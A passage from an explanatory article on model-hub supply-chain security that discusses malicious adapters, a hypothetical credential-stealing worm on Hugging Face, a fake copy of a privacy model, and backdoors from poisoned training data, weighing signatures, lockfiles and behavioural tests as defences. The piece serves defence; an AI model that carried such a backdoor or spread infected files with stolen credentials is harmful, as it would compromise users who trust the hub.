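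Code could also let an adapter spread by itself, which it otherwise cannot do. A script that steals a user's Hugging Face credentials could upload infected files from that user's account, much as the Shai-Hulud worm did on npm. Nobody has reported such a worm on a model hub. The intruders in the July break-in at Hugging Face obtained internal credentials, but Zaban and Shani report that the company found no sign of changes to public models.

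### Whether software tools are enough

Yasmin and colleagues see pretrained models as a new kind of dependency and want tools that manage them as carefully as packages. The attacks seen on hubs so far support this approach. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter relied on a misleading name and a script, so publisher verification and a warning about the script would have helped anyone who paid attention to them. After a backdoor was discovered, versions, signatures and inventories would also help investigators trace the file and contact the people who used it.

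Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the objections that such measures are premature while the technology is changing so fast, or that they require too many resources. Their timings largely address the second objection, at least for signing. The researchers also suggest that hubs adopt signing themselves, so that it doesn't have to be built into software that changes often.

Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that existing tools can be enough, because most of them assume that people can read, compare or rebuild what the tools protect. A signature can expose the change if an outsider replaces an honest author's adapter. But if the author is the attacker, or has unknowingly trained on poisoned data, every signature and hash will be correct, and only testing the adapter's weights or behaviour can find the backdoor.

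Behavioural tests also need the software tools, because a test result is useful only if the user runs the adapter on the base model it was tested with. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for AI systems that would record which adapter belongs with which base. If it also contained the hashes of both files, the adapter's strength and a signed test report, users could confirm that they are about to run the tested combination. They would then get a warning, which they don't get today, that the test no longer applies if they move the adapter to another base model.
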